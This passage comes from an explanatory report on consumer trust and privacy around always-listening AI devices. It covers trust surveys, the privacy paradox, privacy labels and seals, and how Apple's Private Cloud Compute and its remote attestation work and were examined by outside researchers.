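Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, surveyed 11,259 people on six continents in autumn 2024. All of them used at least one smart technology every day, such as a voice assistant, smartwatch, chatbot or robot vacuum cleaner. They rated their trust in AI companies such as OpenAI and Google from 1 to 7. The average was below the midpoint of 4 in ten of the twelve countries. It was 2.97 in Ireland, 3.44 in the United States and 4.59 in Brazil. Trust in social media companies such as Meta was lower, at 3.02 in the United States, and only Brazil's average was above the midpoint.

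People evidently use AI products daily with only modest trust in the companies behind them, which counts against the crude version of the claim that trust is a precondition for use. People could still have trust thresholds, since someone's threshold could be as low as 2. The questions also covered whole groups of companies, so a low rating could come from someone who distrusts Meta but wears an Apple Watch.

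Cvetkovic and colleagues argue that more trust will probably lead to more adoption. They could not test this with their own data, because everyone in the sample was already a user. They did find that in every country, people who felt that technology brought them closer to others trusted AI companies more. Each standard deviation increase in that feeling was associated with 0.17 to 0.40 standard deviations more trust. People with a favourable view of AI also trusted the companies more, except in Ireland.

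Research on smart glasses gives privacy a smaller role in buying decisions than the public debate suggests. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a review of the field, describes a survey of prospective wearers of augmented-reality glasses in the United States and South Korea. In both countries, people who thought the glasses useful were more likely to want them, while privacy concern had no significant direct relationship with wanting them. Privacy concern could still have reduced interest indirectly, by lowering people's general opinion of the glasses. The researchers also surveyed the two countries in different years.

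Privacy concern also differs from distrust. In terms of the calculus, a person can be very concerned because L is high, as it might be for a therapist, and still think a particular vendor is careful. Liao and colleagues measured the two separately. Confidence in how companies handled data clearly distinguished likely buyers from firm refusers. Concern about the data did not clearly distinguish those two groups, although it did distinguish refusers from the undecided. A survey that measures only concern may therefore miss some of the effect of trust.

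Fineberg, Hupfer and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American consumers for the consultancy Deloitte in 2025, and 27% had high trust that technology companies were keeping their data secure. Customers who rated their providers highly for both innovation and data handling spent 62% more a year on devices than those who rated them low on both. Deloitte calls trust "a growth strategy", but trust may not be what causes the extra spending. People who love gadgets probably buy more of them and think better of their makers. Income may matter too, since 34% of households earning $100,000 or more planned to spend more on devices, against 26% of those earning under $50,000.

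Deloitte's own trends also don't fit well with the idea that trust drives spending. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of consumers who thought the benefits of online services outweighed their privacy concerns fell from 58% to 48%, while average household spending on connected devices rose from $764 to $896. That total includes phones and laptops, which few people feel able to give up, so it is weak evidence about demand for an AI pendant.

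Most of these surveys measure whether people intend to adopt a device, and intentions can far exceed sales. *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), from the commercial site Security.org, estimates that as many as 64 million people in the United States could buy smart glasses within a year. By comparison, Meta sold seven million pairs in 2025.

Some people get an ambient device without separately deciding to. Nearly half of the speaker owners in Liao and colleagues' survey had received theirs as a gift. According to Pew Research Center's *About 4 in 10 U.S. adults have a smartwatch* (2026), 37% of American adults have a smartwatch, and many of them will replace it with a model that can summarise conversations. They may choose the new watch for its battery or heart-rate sensor. If trust matters to them, it will matter when they decide whether to turn on the listening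 feature, a decision that sales figures do not record.

### Whether trust comes before ownership or after it

Liao and colleagues point out that a single survey can show only correlations. Owners may have bought a speaker because they trusted the company, or they may have come to trust the company because they own the speaker.

Lau and colleagues found signs that trust can follow from the decision to use a speaker. Most of their users trusted the companies with their data, mainly because they had to if they wanted to use one. A person who already has a microphone in the living room has a motive to believe it is harmless. Other users' trust grew out of experience. One had used Google's products for years and could not recall the company breaking that trust. Such experience is better evidence about the products than about data handling, which users cannot see.

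The correlation would also strengthen if people who lost trust in a vendor unplugged their speakers, because the remaining users would be more trusting on average even if nobody's trust had grown. People who like new technology may also be quicker both to trust its makers and to buy it. Eleven of the 17 users in Lau and colleagues' study saw themselves as early adopters.

Liao and colleagues found that, among people who didn't own a speaker, those with more confidence in the makers were more inclined to buy one. Owning a speaker could not have produced that confidence, so this is the best evidence in these early studies that trust comes first. It isn't conclusive, because wanting a speaker can make people think better of its maker, and enthusiasm for technology could explain both the confidence and the interest in buying.

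*Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey about camera glasses, found that people answering as wearers were less concerned about privacy the more familiar they were with the glasses, while people answering as bystanders stayed worried however well they knew them. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small. Wearers may relax because they benefit from the glasses or control when the camera is on, or people who worry less may be more likely to become experienced wearers. Familiarity did not make the indicator light seem adequate either, as even current users rated it around the middle of the scale.

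To learn whether trust leads people to buy or ownership builds trust, researchers would have to measure trust before people buy and then follow them, or hand out devices at random and see whether trust rises. Gifts come close to the second design because the recipients did not choose the speaker, but they aren't random, since people tend to give gadgets to those who will like them. Experiments that vary a device's price or privacy label can test whether those changes affect willingness to buy, but they usually don't follow people through months of ownership.

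### Why people say one thing and do another

Many people say they care about privacy but give their data away for very little, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, reviews the evidence before disputing the name. In one experiment, nearly 90% of participants said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address in exchange for a loyalty card. In another, shoppers chose between two otherwise identical stores, one of which asked for more sensitive information. They tended to buy from the cheaper store even if it asked for more information, and showed no preference when prices were equal.

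In the best-known field experiment, researchers offered a digital wallet to thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) report in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* that students easily gave up private data for convenience or a small reward. A small incentive sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also listed the available wallets in random order, and the order affected which wallet students chose, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up data. Giving them more information about the privacy trade-offs did not close the gap between their stated preferences and their choices.

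Because the researchers randomised the order, differences between the students cannot explain its effect. The experiment is a weaker guide to ambient devices, because MIT students are not typical consumers and signing up for a wallet is a smaller step than paying for a pendant and wearing it every day. Its most useful lesson for the calculus is that, if irrelevant reassurance can change what people agree to, a buyer's estimate of p can fall while the actual risk stays the same.

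Defenders of the calculus can reply that there is no paradox, because people can value their privacy but value a discount more. This explains the loyalty card but not the effect of the wallets' random order, since the order of a list changes neither the benefit nor the risk. The value people put on privacy also depends on whether they already have it. Cofone cites an experiment in which people wanted more than five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods the ratio is typically about three. So the calculus has no single value for L. An Echo owner whose recordings already stayed at home might demand a lot of money to give that up, yet never have paid extra for it.

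Another explanation is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. Buyers get the discount today, while any harm comes years later. Cofone tested this against a rival explanation, that people do not know what the harm will be. People who know they are prone to temptation should want to limit their own choices in advance, as some savers do with locked accounts, while people who are unsure about the risk should prefer to keep the option of changing their minds. In an online experiment that put a price on both options, participants preferred flexibility, and Cofone concludes that their behaviour is a sensible response to uncertainty. One weakness of the test is that people who give in to temptation without realising it would not pay to restrain themselves either.

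Uncertainty is a very plausible explanation for ambient devices. In the illustration above, the decision depended on whether p was 0.05 or 0.15. No buyer of a pendant can estimate the risk that finely, or say how much harm an overheard remark might do in ten years if the company has a different owner by then. Several non-users in Lau and colleagues' study worried about this, and one said the main thing was "the unanticipated consequences".

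How choices are presented also matters. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment with randomised cookie banners, found that putting options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards whatever was easier to reach. Many dismissed the banner without choosing, so the default applied. Ambient devices have many such settings, and the vendor decides how many taps it takes to find them. How people use these settings is therefore poor evidence of what they want. Eleven of Lau and colleagues' 17 users knew about the speaker's mute button, but only two used it, one of them to stop a child playing with the speaker. Others thought pressing a button defeated the purpose of a hands-free device, and several distrusted the button and would rather have unplugged the speaker.

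The gap may also come partly from comparing two different things. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whose argument both Cofone and Herriger and colleagues discuss, holds that attitudes are broad judgements about privacy, while behaviour is a choice about a particular risk in a particular setting. A person who values privacy highly can therefore ask a speaker to play music without being inconsistent. Liao and colleagues found that, after allowing for confidence in how voice assistants handle data, people with stronger general privacy concerns were more likely to be considering a speaker, which supports Solove's view. Resignation explains some of the gap too. Two of Lau and colleagues' users had once worked hard to protect their privacy but gave up because avoiding the big companies' services took too much time.

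These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different remedies. Cofone wants clearer information about data practices and a right to have data deleted later. The MIT experiment gives reason to doubt that clearer information would help, since students who got more of it still went against their own preferences. It gives less reason to doubt deletion, which helps people who discover the risk only after buying the device.

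## What privacy promises and labels do to willingness to buy

Buyers of an AI pendant cannot measure the chance that its vendor will mishandle their data, so they estimate it partly from what the vendor tells them. A privacy assurance is any statement, label or seal that a vendor uses to tell users it handles their data well. In the privacy calculus, an assurance can lower p, the buyer's estimate of the risk, whether or not the assurance is true. A vendor has more reason to keep its assurances true when a false claim would be expensive.

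### Four kinds of assurance and the cost of a false one

A slogan such as "built for privacy" is the easiest assurance to abuse. It contains no claim that anyone could prove false, so the vendor risks little more than embarrassment if a scandal breaks.

A privacy policy makes definite promises, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that breaks them. The company then faces legal fees, some bad publicity and often an order under which further breaches can bring fines. But somebody has to notice the breach first, and few customers read the policy. Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, cite American research in which 70% of people disagreed that privacy policies are easy to understand. Most of those who had seen policies on popular websites thought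 that a link to one meant their data was safe. A vendor can therefore gain some trust by having a policy, whatever is in it.

A standardised label that the vendor fills in makes claims similar to those in a privacy policy, but in fixed wording. Apple requires one from developers who sell through its App Store. Lying on a label carries much the same legal risk as lying in a policy, but it is easier to spot because rivals, journalists and researchers can compare one product's entries with another's. *Ask the Experts* (Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes a label of this kind for connected devices, designed with 22 privacy and security specialists. The package shows the main facts, and a link or QR code leads to a web page with the rest. The specialists included some entries that most buyers would not understand, mainly so that experts could hold companies to account.

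A third party that checks a label or seal can catch a false claim before the product goes on sale, and can withdraw its approval later. A vendor that lies therefore risks losing the seal and the sales it brought. That risk depends on how thoroughly the third party checks, and the vendor usually pays for the check.

### Experiments on paying more

Tsai and colleagues tested whether people would pay more for privacy. They recruited shoppers in Pittsburgh, excluding those who saw little privacy risk in buying online, and asked each to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator from real shops with their own credit card. Participants received $45 and kept whatever they did not spend.

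All participants used a search engine that listed shops with their prices. One group saw up to four green boxes beside some of the shops, which rated their privacy policies. Another group saw the same boxes but read that they rated the site's accessibility for people with impaired vision, and a control group saw no boxes. The cheapest shop came first and had no rating. Shops with better ratings charged about 25 cents more for each step up in rating.

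People who saw the privacy ratings paid an average of 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the vibrator than people who saw no boxes, a premium of about 4%. The accessibility boxes made no significant difference, so the privacy group was responding to the privacy information in the boxes. In the final version of the study, 47.4% of the privacy group bought their batteries from the shop with the best privacy rating, against 5.6% of those without ratings, according to INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011). For the vibrator, the shares were 33.3% and zero.

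The experiment could not have found a large premium, because the best-rated shop near the top of the list cost only about 75 cents more than the cheapest. The groups were small, at about 16 people each, and nine recruits refused to buy the vibrator, so the results for the more sensitive purchase leave out some of the people who minded most. The search engine based its ratings on the shops' own policies, and nobody checked whether the shops followed them, so participants were paying extra for promises that might not have been kept.

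Sixteen years later, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues asked a similar question about household devices with a network connection in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* The researchers told 130 people that the study was market research for a retailer and that they could earn a discount coupon for a new smart speaker or smoke detector priced at $60. Participants then chose between two coupons in each row of a table. For example, one coupon gave $35 off a speaker that would get no security updates, and the other gave a discount on the same speaker with automatic updates. The second coupon started at $35 and fell by $5 a row to $10. Someone who chose the speaker with updates at $25 off, but not at $20 off, would pay between $10 and $15 for the updates.

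The researchers said that one row, drawn at random, would decide which coupon each person got, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly. There was actually no device to buy, and everyone received $10 and an explanation afterwards. Because participants believed money was at stake, their answers are better evidence than answers to a plain survey, but none of them had to spend any money.

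People would pay the most, about $13 extra, for the vendor to store their data in the cloud without identifying details rather than under their name. They would pay about $12 to stop the vendor sharing data with third parties, and about the same to stop it making money from the data. They considered a device that stored nothing in the cloud less risky than one that stored anonymous data there, but they would pay about $7.50 more for the latter, mainly because they wanted the functions that came with cloud storage. This is a problem for a vendor like Apple, whose Siri Recap keeps less data than its rivals do and is less useful as a result.

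More than half of participants' definitions of "identifiable" cloud storage on the label were wrong. Many people thought it meant that only they could log in and see their data, so they mistook a privacy risk for a protection. People who defined the entries correctly would pay about $4 more for the better practice. A vendor that depends on secure hardware has even more to explain, since few buyers have heard of it.

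In a second round, 50 people compared three versions of the speaker. One label listed good practices on all five points the researchers tested, one listed bad practices on all five, and one read "not disclosed" throughout. People would pay about $34 more for the speaker with the good label than for the one with the undisclosed label, a difference of over half the speaker's price. This probably overstates what shoppers would pay, because the researchers excluded everyone who misunderstood any entry on the label, and the label was the only difference between the speakers.

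The comparison between the other two labels matters more for how vendors behave. People would pay about $23 more for a speaker whose label disclosed nothing than for one whose label disclosed bad practices, because they assumed that a silent vendor did roughly what other vendors do. A careless vendor therefore does better by leaving the label blank. In Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023), Emami-Naeini recommends a mandatory label for this reason.

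### Which entries change people's minds

In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception* (2021), Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues asked 1,371 Americans to imagine buying a smart speaker or a smart light bulb for themselves, a friend or a relative, at a price within their budget. Each person saw three scenarios, each with a single entry from a privacy and security label, and rated how that entry changed the risk they perceived and their willingness to buy.

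The table gives odds ratios for five practices, each comparing an entry with a neutral one that stated the vendor collects data only to make the device work. The two middle columns show how much the worse version of a practice raised the odds of a bad reaction, and the last two show how much the better version raised the odds of a good one.

| Practice (worse version / better version) | Worse version: sees more risk | Worse version: less willing to buy | Better version: sees less risk | Better version: more willing to buy |
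|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sold (to third parties / to nobody) | 26.6 | 24.1 | 20.7 | 11.1 |
| Data shared (with third parties / with nobody) | 13.1 | 10.8 | 50.9 | 18.5 |
| Cloud retention (indefinite / none) | 10.4 | 8.5 | 50.9 | 13.7 |
| Inferences about the user (drawn / not drawn) | 5.6 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Collection (continuous / only on demand) | 4.8 | 4.4 | 14.0 | 7.0 |

In the researchers' model, the neutral entry would make roughly 31% of people less willing to buy a light bulb for themselves if they did not already own one. An entry stating that the vendor sells the data would have that effect on roughly 92%. The odds ratio of 24 therefore corresponds to about three times as many people reacting, not 24 times as many.

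For these five practices, bad entries reduced people's willingness to buy about as much as they raised the sense of risk. Good entries reassured people a great deal but increased their willingness to buy much less. The same was true of requiring a second proof of identity at login, which many people found safer but a nuisance. Vendors may therefore gain less from advertising good practices than they would lose by admitting to bad ones. Emami-Naeini and colleagues expected all these effects to be smaller on a full label, where each entry would get less attention.

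A label promising to fix security flaws within a month made people see more risk in a device and want it less. The researchers had expected the promise to reassure people, because industry guidelines at the time allowed a month to fix the most serious flaws. Most people said they wanted fixes within days. A vendor that meets the industry guidelines and says so on its label can therefore lose customers to one that discloses nothing.

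Some of these entries would not help buyers compare ambient devices. The vendor of any device that listens all day has to declare continuous collection, so that entry would not distinguish a Bee from a rival pendant. The inference entry would be more useful, because a vendor whose app tells people that they are anxious about their home would have to declare that it draws conclusions about their state of mind.

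Security updates are easier to put on a label, because anyone can see whether an update arrived on time. In *Security Update Labels*, Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2019) proposed a compulsory label stating the date until which the manufacturer guarantees updates and the longest it will take to fix a reported flaw. A manufacturer that guarantees nothing would have to say so on the label. No third party would test the product first, but buyers could claim compensation for a late or faulty fix, so false promises would cost the manufacturer money even if no regulator acted.

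Morgner and colleagues tested how much buyers care about updates with a conjoint study, which estimates the importance of each product feature from the choices people make between products. In December 2018, 1,466 people in Germany were shown either home cameras or weather stations. Ten times, each person picked one of four invented products or chose to buy none. For the camera, the length of the update guarantee accounted for 31% of the choice, price for 15% and the speed of fixes for 14%. For the weather station, which people thought less risky, the figures were 20%, 17% and 16%.

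These percentages depend on the options the researchers offered. Prices ranged only from €100 to €160, while guarantees ranged from none to six years, and a wider range of prices would probably have made price matter more. Respondents had also just read an explanation of every feature and taken a quiz on it, and they spent no money. Still, two of the ten choices allow a direct comparison. Against the same three competitors, 6.6% of people picked one camera when it had no update guarantee, and 53.4% picked it when it came with six years of updates and fixes within ten days.

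### What happens in shops

Few real buyers are shown privacy information the way participants in these experiments were. Emami-Naeini, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior*, interviewed 24 people about connected devices they had bought. Most had not thought about privacy or security before buying and became concerned only afterwards, through news reports, friends or something odd the device did. A label cannot affect a purchase if the buyer never looks for it, though it may matter to owners who check it later.

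Sales records avoid the problem of people giving the answers they think researchers want. In *IoT Market Dynamics*, Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024) matched monthly sales from a large Dutch online shop between January 2019 and August 2023 with the Dutch consumer association's laboratory ratings of cameras, printers, smart speakers and smartwatches. After allowing for price and other factors, devices whose security and privacy rating was 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale sold 56% more. A comparable improvement in the overall rating, which also covered qualities such as ease of use, was associated with only 17% higher sales. The link between privacy and sales was strong for cheap devices and faded as prices rose.

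Vetrivel and colleagues do not claim that better privacy caused the extra sales, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did. Most shoppers would not have seen the laboratory ratings, and customers' own reviews were unrelated to them. A large, familiar brand may simply have both better engineers and more customers.

The Dutch data also cover an official label. Since 2020 the government has required online shops to display how long a device will get updates. Devices for which the shop gave this information in full sold 69% more, other things being equal. Yet only 27.8% of the product pages studied had complete information on at least one of the two shops examined, and 4.3% had it on both. The few devices with complete information on both shops had significantly better expert ratings for updates. When some vendors leave a legally required label blank, the blank is therefore a clue to poorer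 update support, but shoppers would have to know that to use it.

### Why bad vendors seek good seals

A privacy seal from an independent body does not guarantee that a website is trustworthy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested the best-known privacy seal of the early web, awarded by a company called TRUSTe. It used data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software signed up to sites with fresh email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the programs the sites offered to check for spyware. By these tests, 5.4% of the 924 sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

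Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, explains what visitors should have made of this. A seal gives them reason for more confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

which means that good sites must be likelier to carry the seal than bad ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites carried it, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who started out 97.5% confident in a site, the average for the whole sample, should have become less confident on seeing the seal, at 94.6%.

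Economists call this adverse selection: the people or firms that come forward for something are disproportionately the bad risks. A vendor has reason to seek a seal if

G > F + C

where G is the extra profit from looking trustworthy, F is the fee and C is the cost of improving its practices enough to pass. When the checks are strict, C is high for a careless vendor and close to zero for a careful one, so mainly careful vendors apply. When the checks are lax, C is low for everybody and the decision turns on G. A famous company with a good name gains little from a seal, since its customers already trust it. A company that people have reason to doubt gains a lot.

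According to Edelman, TRUSTe's checks were lax. It charged up to $7,999 a year, relied heavily on what applicants reported about themselves, and had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later found had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users against its own policy.

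Visitors may continue to trust a worthless seal. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and that visitors who learned slowly kept judging the seal by them. The share of untrustworthy sites among all TRUSTe members rose from zero in January 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to change something first. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things like junk mail and unwanted software, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, so a site could fail Edelman's test without breaking any promise to TRUSTe. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that visitors read the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. The result is evidence that the seal is a poor guide for visitors, but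 it doesn't show that members were breaking TRUSTe's rules.

In 2014 the FTC cast doubt on TRUSTe's claim to be rigorous, alleging that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of its advertised annual re-checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check, and accepted an order that allowed fines of up to $16,000 for each later violation. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. TRUSTe's terms forbade visitors to rely on its certifications, so anyone misled by one had little claim against the company.

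Adverse selection is not inevitable. The Better Business Bureau, an American network of business associations, ran a rival seal for which it evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local branch. Only three of the 287 sites with this seal in Edelman's sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy, though the group was too small for the difference from other sites to be statistically reliable. The checks were slow, few companies signed up, and the Bureau closed the scheme to new applicants.

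An unknown start-up selling an AI pendant would gain more from a privacy seal than Apple would. Wanting one is not a sign of bad faith, because honest newcomers also need a way to stand out. Only strict checks can separate honest newcomers from dishonest ones.

### Official labels

Governments differ in how far they require security labels and how far they check them. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission approved the Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024 as a voluntary logo for wireless consumer products that pass tests in an accredited laboratory. A QR code beside the logo is meant to link to details such as how long the product will receive updates. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to run the programme, withdrew in December 2025. Because the mark is voluntary, a vendor with poor security can leave it off and let buyers assume that the product is about average, a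 weakness that Emami-Naeini's experiment exposed.

British ministers announced in 2019 that they planned to require a label covering default passwords, the reporting of security flaws and how long a product would receive updates, as Emami-Naeini and colleagues noted in *Ask the Experts*. The law that took effect in April 2024 imposed duties on manufacturers in all three areas but did not require a label. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require connected products to meet security standards and manufacturers to state how long they will support their products. Most manufacturers will assess their own products against the standards.

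These schemes mainly cover security, meaning whether an intruder can get into the device. A pendant could pass all of them even if its vendor kept every transcript for years and used them to train models, as long as the vendor secured the transcripts and disclosed these practices. Buyers in the experiments cared at least as much about who gets their data as about passwords and updates. An official label covering retention, model training and human review would give wearers more of the information they need, but inspectors would have to examine the vendor's servers as well as the device, and do so again whenever the software changed.

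## Technical limits on what the vendor can access

Some companies now make devices that check which software a server is running before sending it anything. They also publish that software so that outsiders can look for flaws. Apple's Siri Recap is a useful example because Apple has described each step a conversation goes through, including in an 11-page privacy paper that 9to5Mac quotes.

### From the microphone to the summary

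On the watch, sound from the microphone goes into a memory buffer inside the Secure Exclave, a hardware-isolated part of the S11 chip. According to Apple, the buffer is inaccessible to the operating system, apps, the wearer and the company itself. For Live Rewind, which needs only the last 15 seconds, new audio continuously overwrites the old.

When the watch picks up conversation for Siri Recap, the exclave encrypts the audio and sends it to a matching exclave in the wearer's iPhone. Software there decrypts and transcribes the audio, then condenses the text to less than half its length. The software drops filler words, repetition and anything that suggests the tone of the conversation, but keeps the topics. The phone then encrypts the condensed text and sends it, with some contextual information, to Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple uses for AI tasks too demanding for a phone. A model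 there writes the summary and returns it, again encrypted, to the phone and watch. If the wearer syncs summaries through iCloud, Apple's online storage service, the devices encrypt them with keys that Apple does not hold.

The system condenses the data before it reaches Private Cloud Compute, so an intruder there would find only the shortened text, while an intruder in the watch's buffer would hear voices. In the terms of the privacy calculus, isolating the data lowers p, the chance that someone misuses it, and condensing it lowers L, the harm if they do. Condensing protects some conversations more than others. It removes a lot from an hour of gossip, but "she has asked for a divorce" is as sensitive as a longer account of the same news.

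### How a phone checks a server it cannot see

Encryption protects data in transit and on disk, but a server has to decrypt text before a model can summarise it, and whoever runs the server can normally read the text then. A trusted execution environment addresses this problem by isolating part of a processor so that the rest of the system, and ideally the operator, cannot read the data inside. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) explain in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* that many Android phones already use one for jobs such as mobile payments. Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers apply the same idea to the whole machine.

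Isolation achieves little if the program inside the isolated area copies everything to a file. The phone therefore also has to know which program is running there. Remote attestation is cryptographic evidence, sent by a computer, of the software it is running. In outline, it works like this:

1. As the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing any part of the file changes the hash.
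2. The hardware signs the hashes with a secret key built into the chip, so nobody without the key can forge them.
3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the hashes in a public log of the releases that the company has approved.
4. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only a server that passed can read it. If either fails, the phone sends that server nothing.

Attestation alone proves that a server runs a particular program, but that program could still be dishonest, so the public log matters too. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apple publishes the software behind the log and provides a test environment where researchers can run it. If Apple wanted to alter its server software to spy on users, it would have to publish the altered version first, or phones would not connect to its servers. The log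 can't stop a company from publishing bad software, but someone may discover the problem by inspecting what was published.

Apple Must quotes the five requirements that Apple sets for the system. "Stateless computation" means that servers keep nothing after they answer. "Enforceable guarantees" rest on the technology, not on a policy. "No privileged runtime access" means that Apple's engineers have no special way into a running server. "Verifiable transparency" refers to the published software, and "non-targetability" means that an attacker should not be able to single out one person's requests.

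To meet that last requirement, Apple has to hide who is making each request. The request first goes to a relay run by another company. The relay receives the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, while Apple's servers can process the request but don't receive the address. This works as long as Apple and the relay company do not share this information with each other. To keep out people who aren't entitled to use the service, Apple also requires each phone to present digital tokens that Apple signed without seeing their contents, as a clerk might sign a slip through a sealed carbon envelope. Apple can later recognise its signature without knowing which phone received it.

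Apple says it may still collect the approximate size of a request, the feature that sent it and the time it took, without linking any of this to an account. Owners can turn on a report in their iPhone's settings and export a file showing the requests sent to Private Cloud Compute, including those that began on a watch.

### What researchers found when they looked

Dittmar and colleagues, most of them at German universities, examined the system from the outside. Apple publishes documentation and some source code, but the programs on phones and Macs come in compiled form, which is hard to read. The researchers therefore switched off some of the security protections on a Mac mini, recorded the messages its programs exchanged, and used them to infer how the system works. They then confirmed that an iPhone made for security research worked in the same way.

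The main finding supports Apple. The devices used the protocol that Apple describes, and the servers' answers did not depend on earlier requests, as expected if the servers store nothing. The second result is weaker evidence, since a server could store a request without letting it affect later answers.

The researchers also found that the servers checked tokens less strictly than Apple's documents implied. Each device trades a long-lived pass for batches of tokens that are each supposed to work once, but in the tests a token worked two to five times. The servers accepted tokens and passes copied from a different Mac, although according to Apple's documentation they check that the two belong together. They also accepted a pass whose signature the researchers had replaced with zeros. The published source code includes a signature check, but it did not seem to be active.

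None of these flaws let the researchers read anyone's requests. Most of them weaken Apple's control over who uses the service, which is a bigger problem for Apple than for users. One affects privacy because each token comes with an extra value that ties it to the device's pass. Anyone who held the token, the value and the pass could tell which requests came from the same device. Only the server that handles the request receives all three, so the risk is limited unless someone takes over that server. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

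The inactive signature check has only a small effect on security, but it may matter more to anyone deciding how much to rely on the design, because it shows that reading the published code is not enough to know what the servers do. Apple's builds are also not reproducible. With a reproducible build, an outsider can compile the published source code and get exactly the file that the company runs, which confirms that the file came from that code. Apple has not released the full source code, and researchers cannot make this comparison even for the parts it has released.

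Glenn Fleishman, in Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), notes that Apple also paid an outside researcher $150,000 for finding a weakness in Private Cloud Compute. The payment is some evidence that Apple's invitation to outsiders is sincere, but it also means that the system went into service with a serious flaw.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that Apple's model did worse than competing models on standard question-and-answer tests. On one widely used test, it trailed Google's best model at the time by 17 to 23 percentage points. They finished the work in March 2026, before Siri Recap existed and before Apple began using newer models developed with Google. The accuracy figures are therefore out of date, and the security findings are not a test of the watch.

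### What the design leaves to trust

Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs the evidence. In Apple's data centres, Apple makes that chip, so a customer who distrusts the company still has to rely on its hardware for evidence about its software. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the work would also run in Google's data centres. There it depends on protections in NVIDIA's graphics processors, Intel's main processors and Google's Titan security chip, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026).

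Adding manufacturers creates a risk, because the graphics processor and the main processor both handle users' data and a serious flaw in either might expose it. It also makes the evidence harder for a dishonest Apple to fake, because Apple is no longer the only company vouching for the hardware. Apple says its five requirements have not changed, and Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two senior engineers at Google, say the platform meets them. Both companies have an interest in saying so. More usefully, they built part of the underlying software as open source, which Google Cloud describes as a way to make the system verifiable. In its account of Siri Recap, Apple says the feature uses Private Cloud Compute, but not whose data centres handle the summaries.

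Google has a similar system, Private AI Compute. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) notes that its architecture is public and that the security firm NCC Group has conducted a review of limited scope. An independent examination of Private Cloud Compute was also narrow, covering how Apple prepares its servers for service but not how the AI service behaves. Reviewers whom a company lets in can see things that outsiders can't, but their report describes only the version they saw, whereas a public log lets outsiders examine each new version without inside help. A company that offered both would give its customers better evidence than one that offered either alone. Chung and Badhe, who work for Google, did not rate Private AI Compute and acknowledge that this limits comparisons between vendors.

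Chung and Badhe argue that where the computing happens gets too much attention. Processing data on the device keeps it away from remote servers but does not determine what the software collects, infers, keeps or shares. An assistant that runs entirely on a phone can still combine a calendar, a private email and a half-written draft into a conclusion that none of them contained. They also point out that people who share a device, including survivors of domestic abuse, may have more to fear from someone at home who searches the assistant's history than from a distant company. For the same reason, Apple's inability to read Siri Recap summaries does little to keep them private between partners who share a passcode.

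Chung and Badhe rated Private Cloud Compute and three other systems, from Apple, Google and Microsoft, on five aspects of privacy, using a scale from 0 to 3. They gave Private Cloud Compute a 2 for how it handles stored data, because Apple specifies in detail how the servers avoid keeping requests. It got a 1 for limiting the data it takes in, keeping different parts of a person's life apart, and accountability. They could not settle on a rating for whether users get proper notice when data leaves the device. Google's Android system did no better. The ratings are based on documents, not tests, so a low score may mean that a company published too little evidence rather than that its protection is poor.

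The audit also explains why a strong cloud design is not enough to show that the whole product is trustworthy. The guarantees of Private Cloud Compute begin once the phone has assembled its request, so they do not show that the phone sent only what the task needed. The watch and the phone also do much of the work in Siri Recap. Apple invites outside experts to verify its promise about the cloud servers "at any time", but makes no such offer in the same document about the two exclaves.

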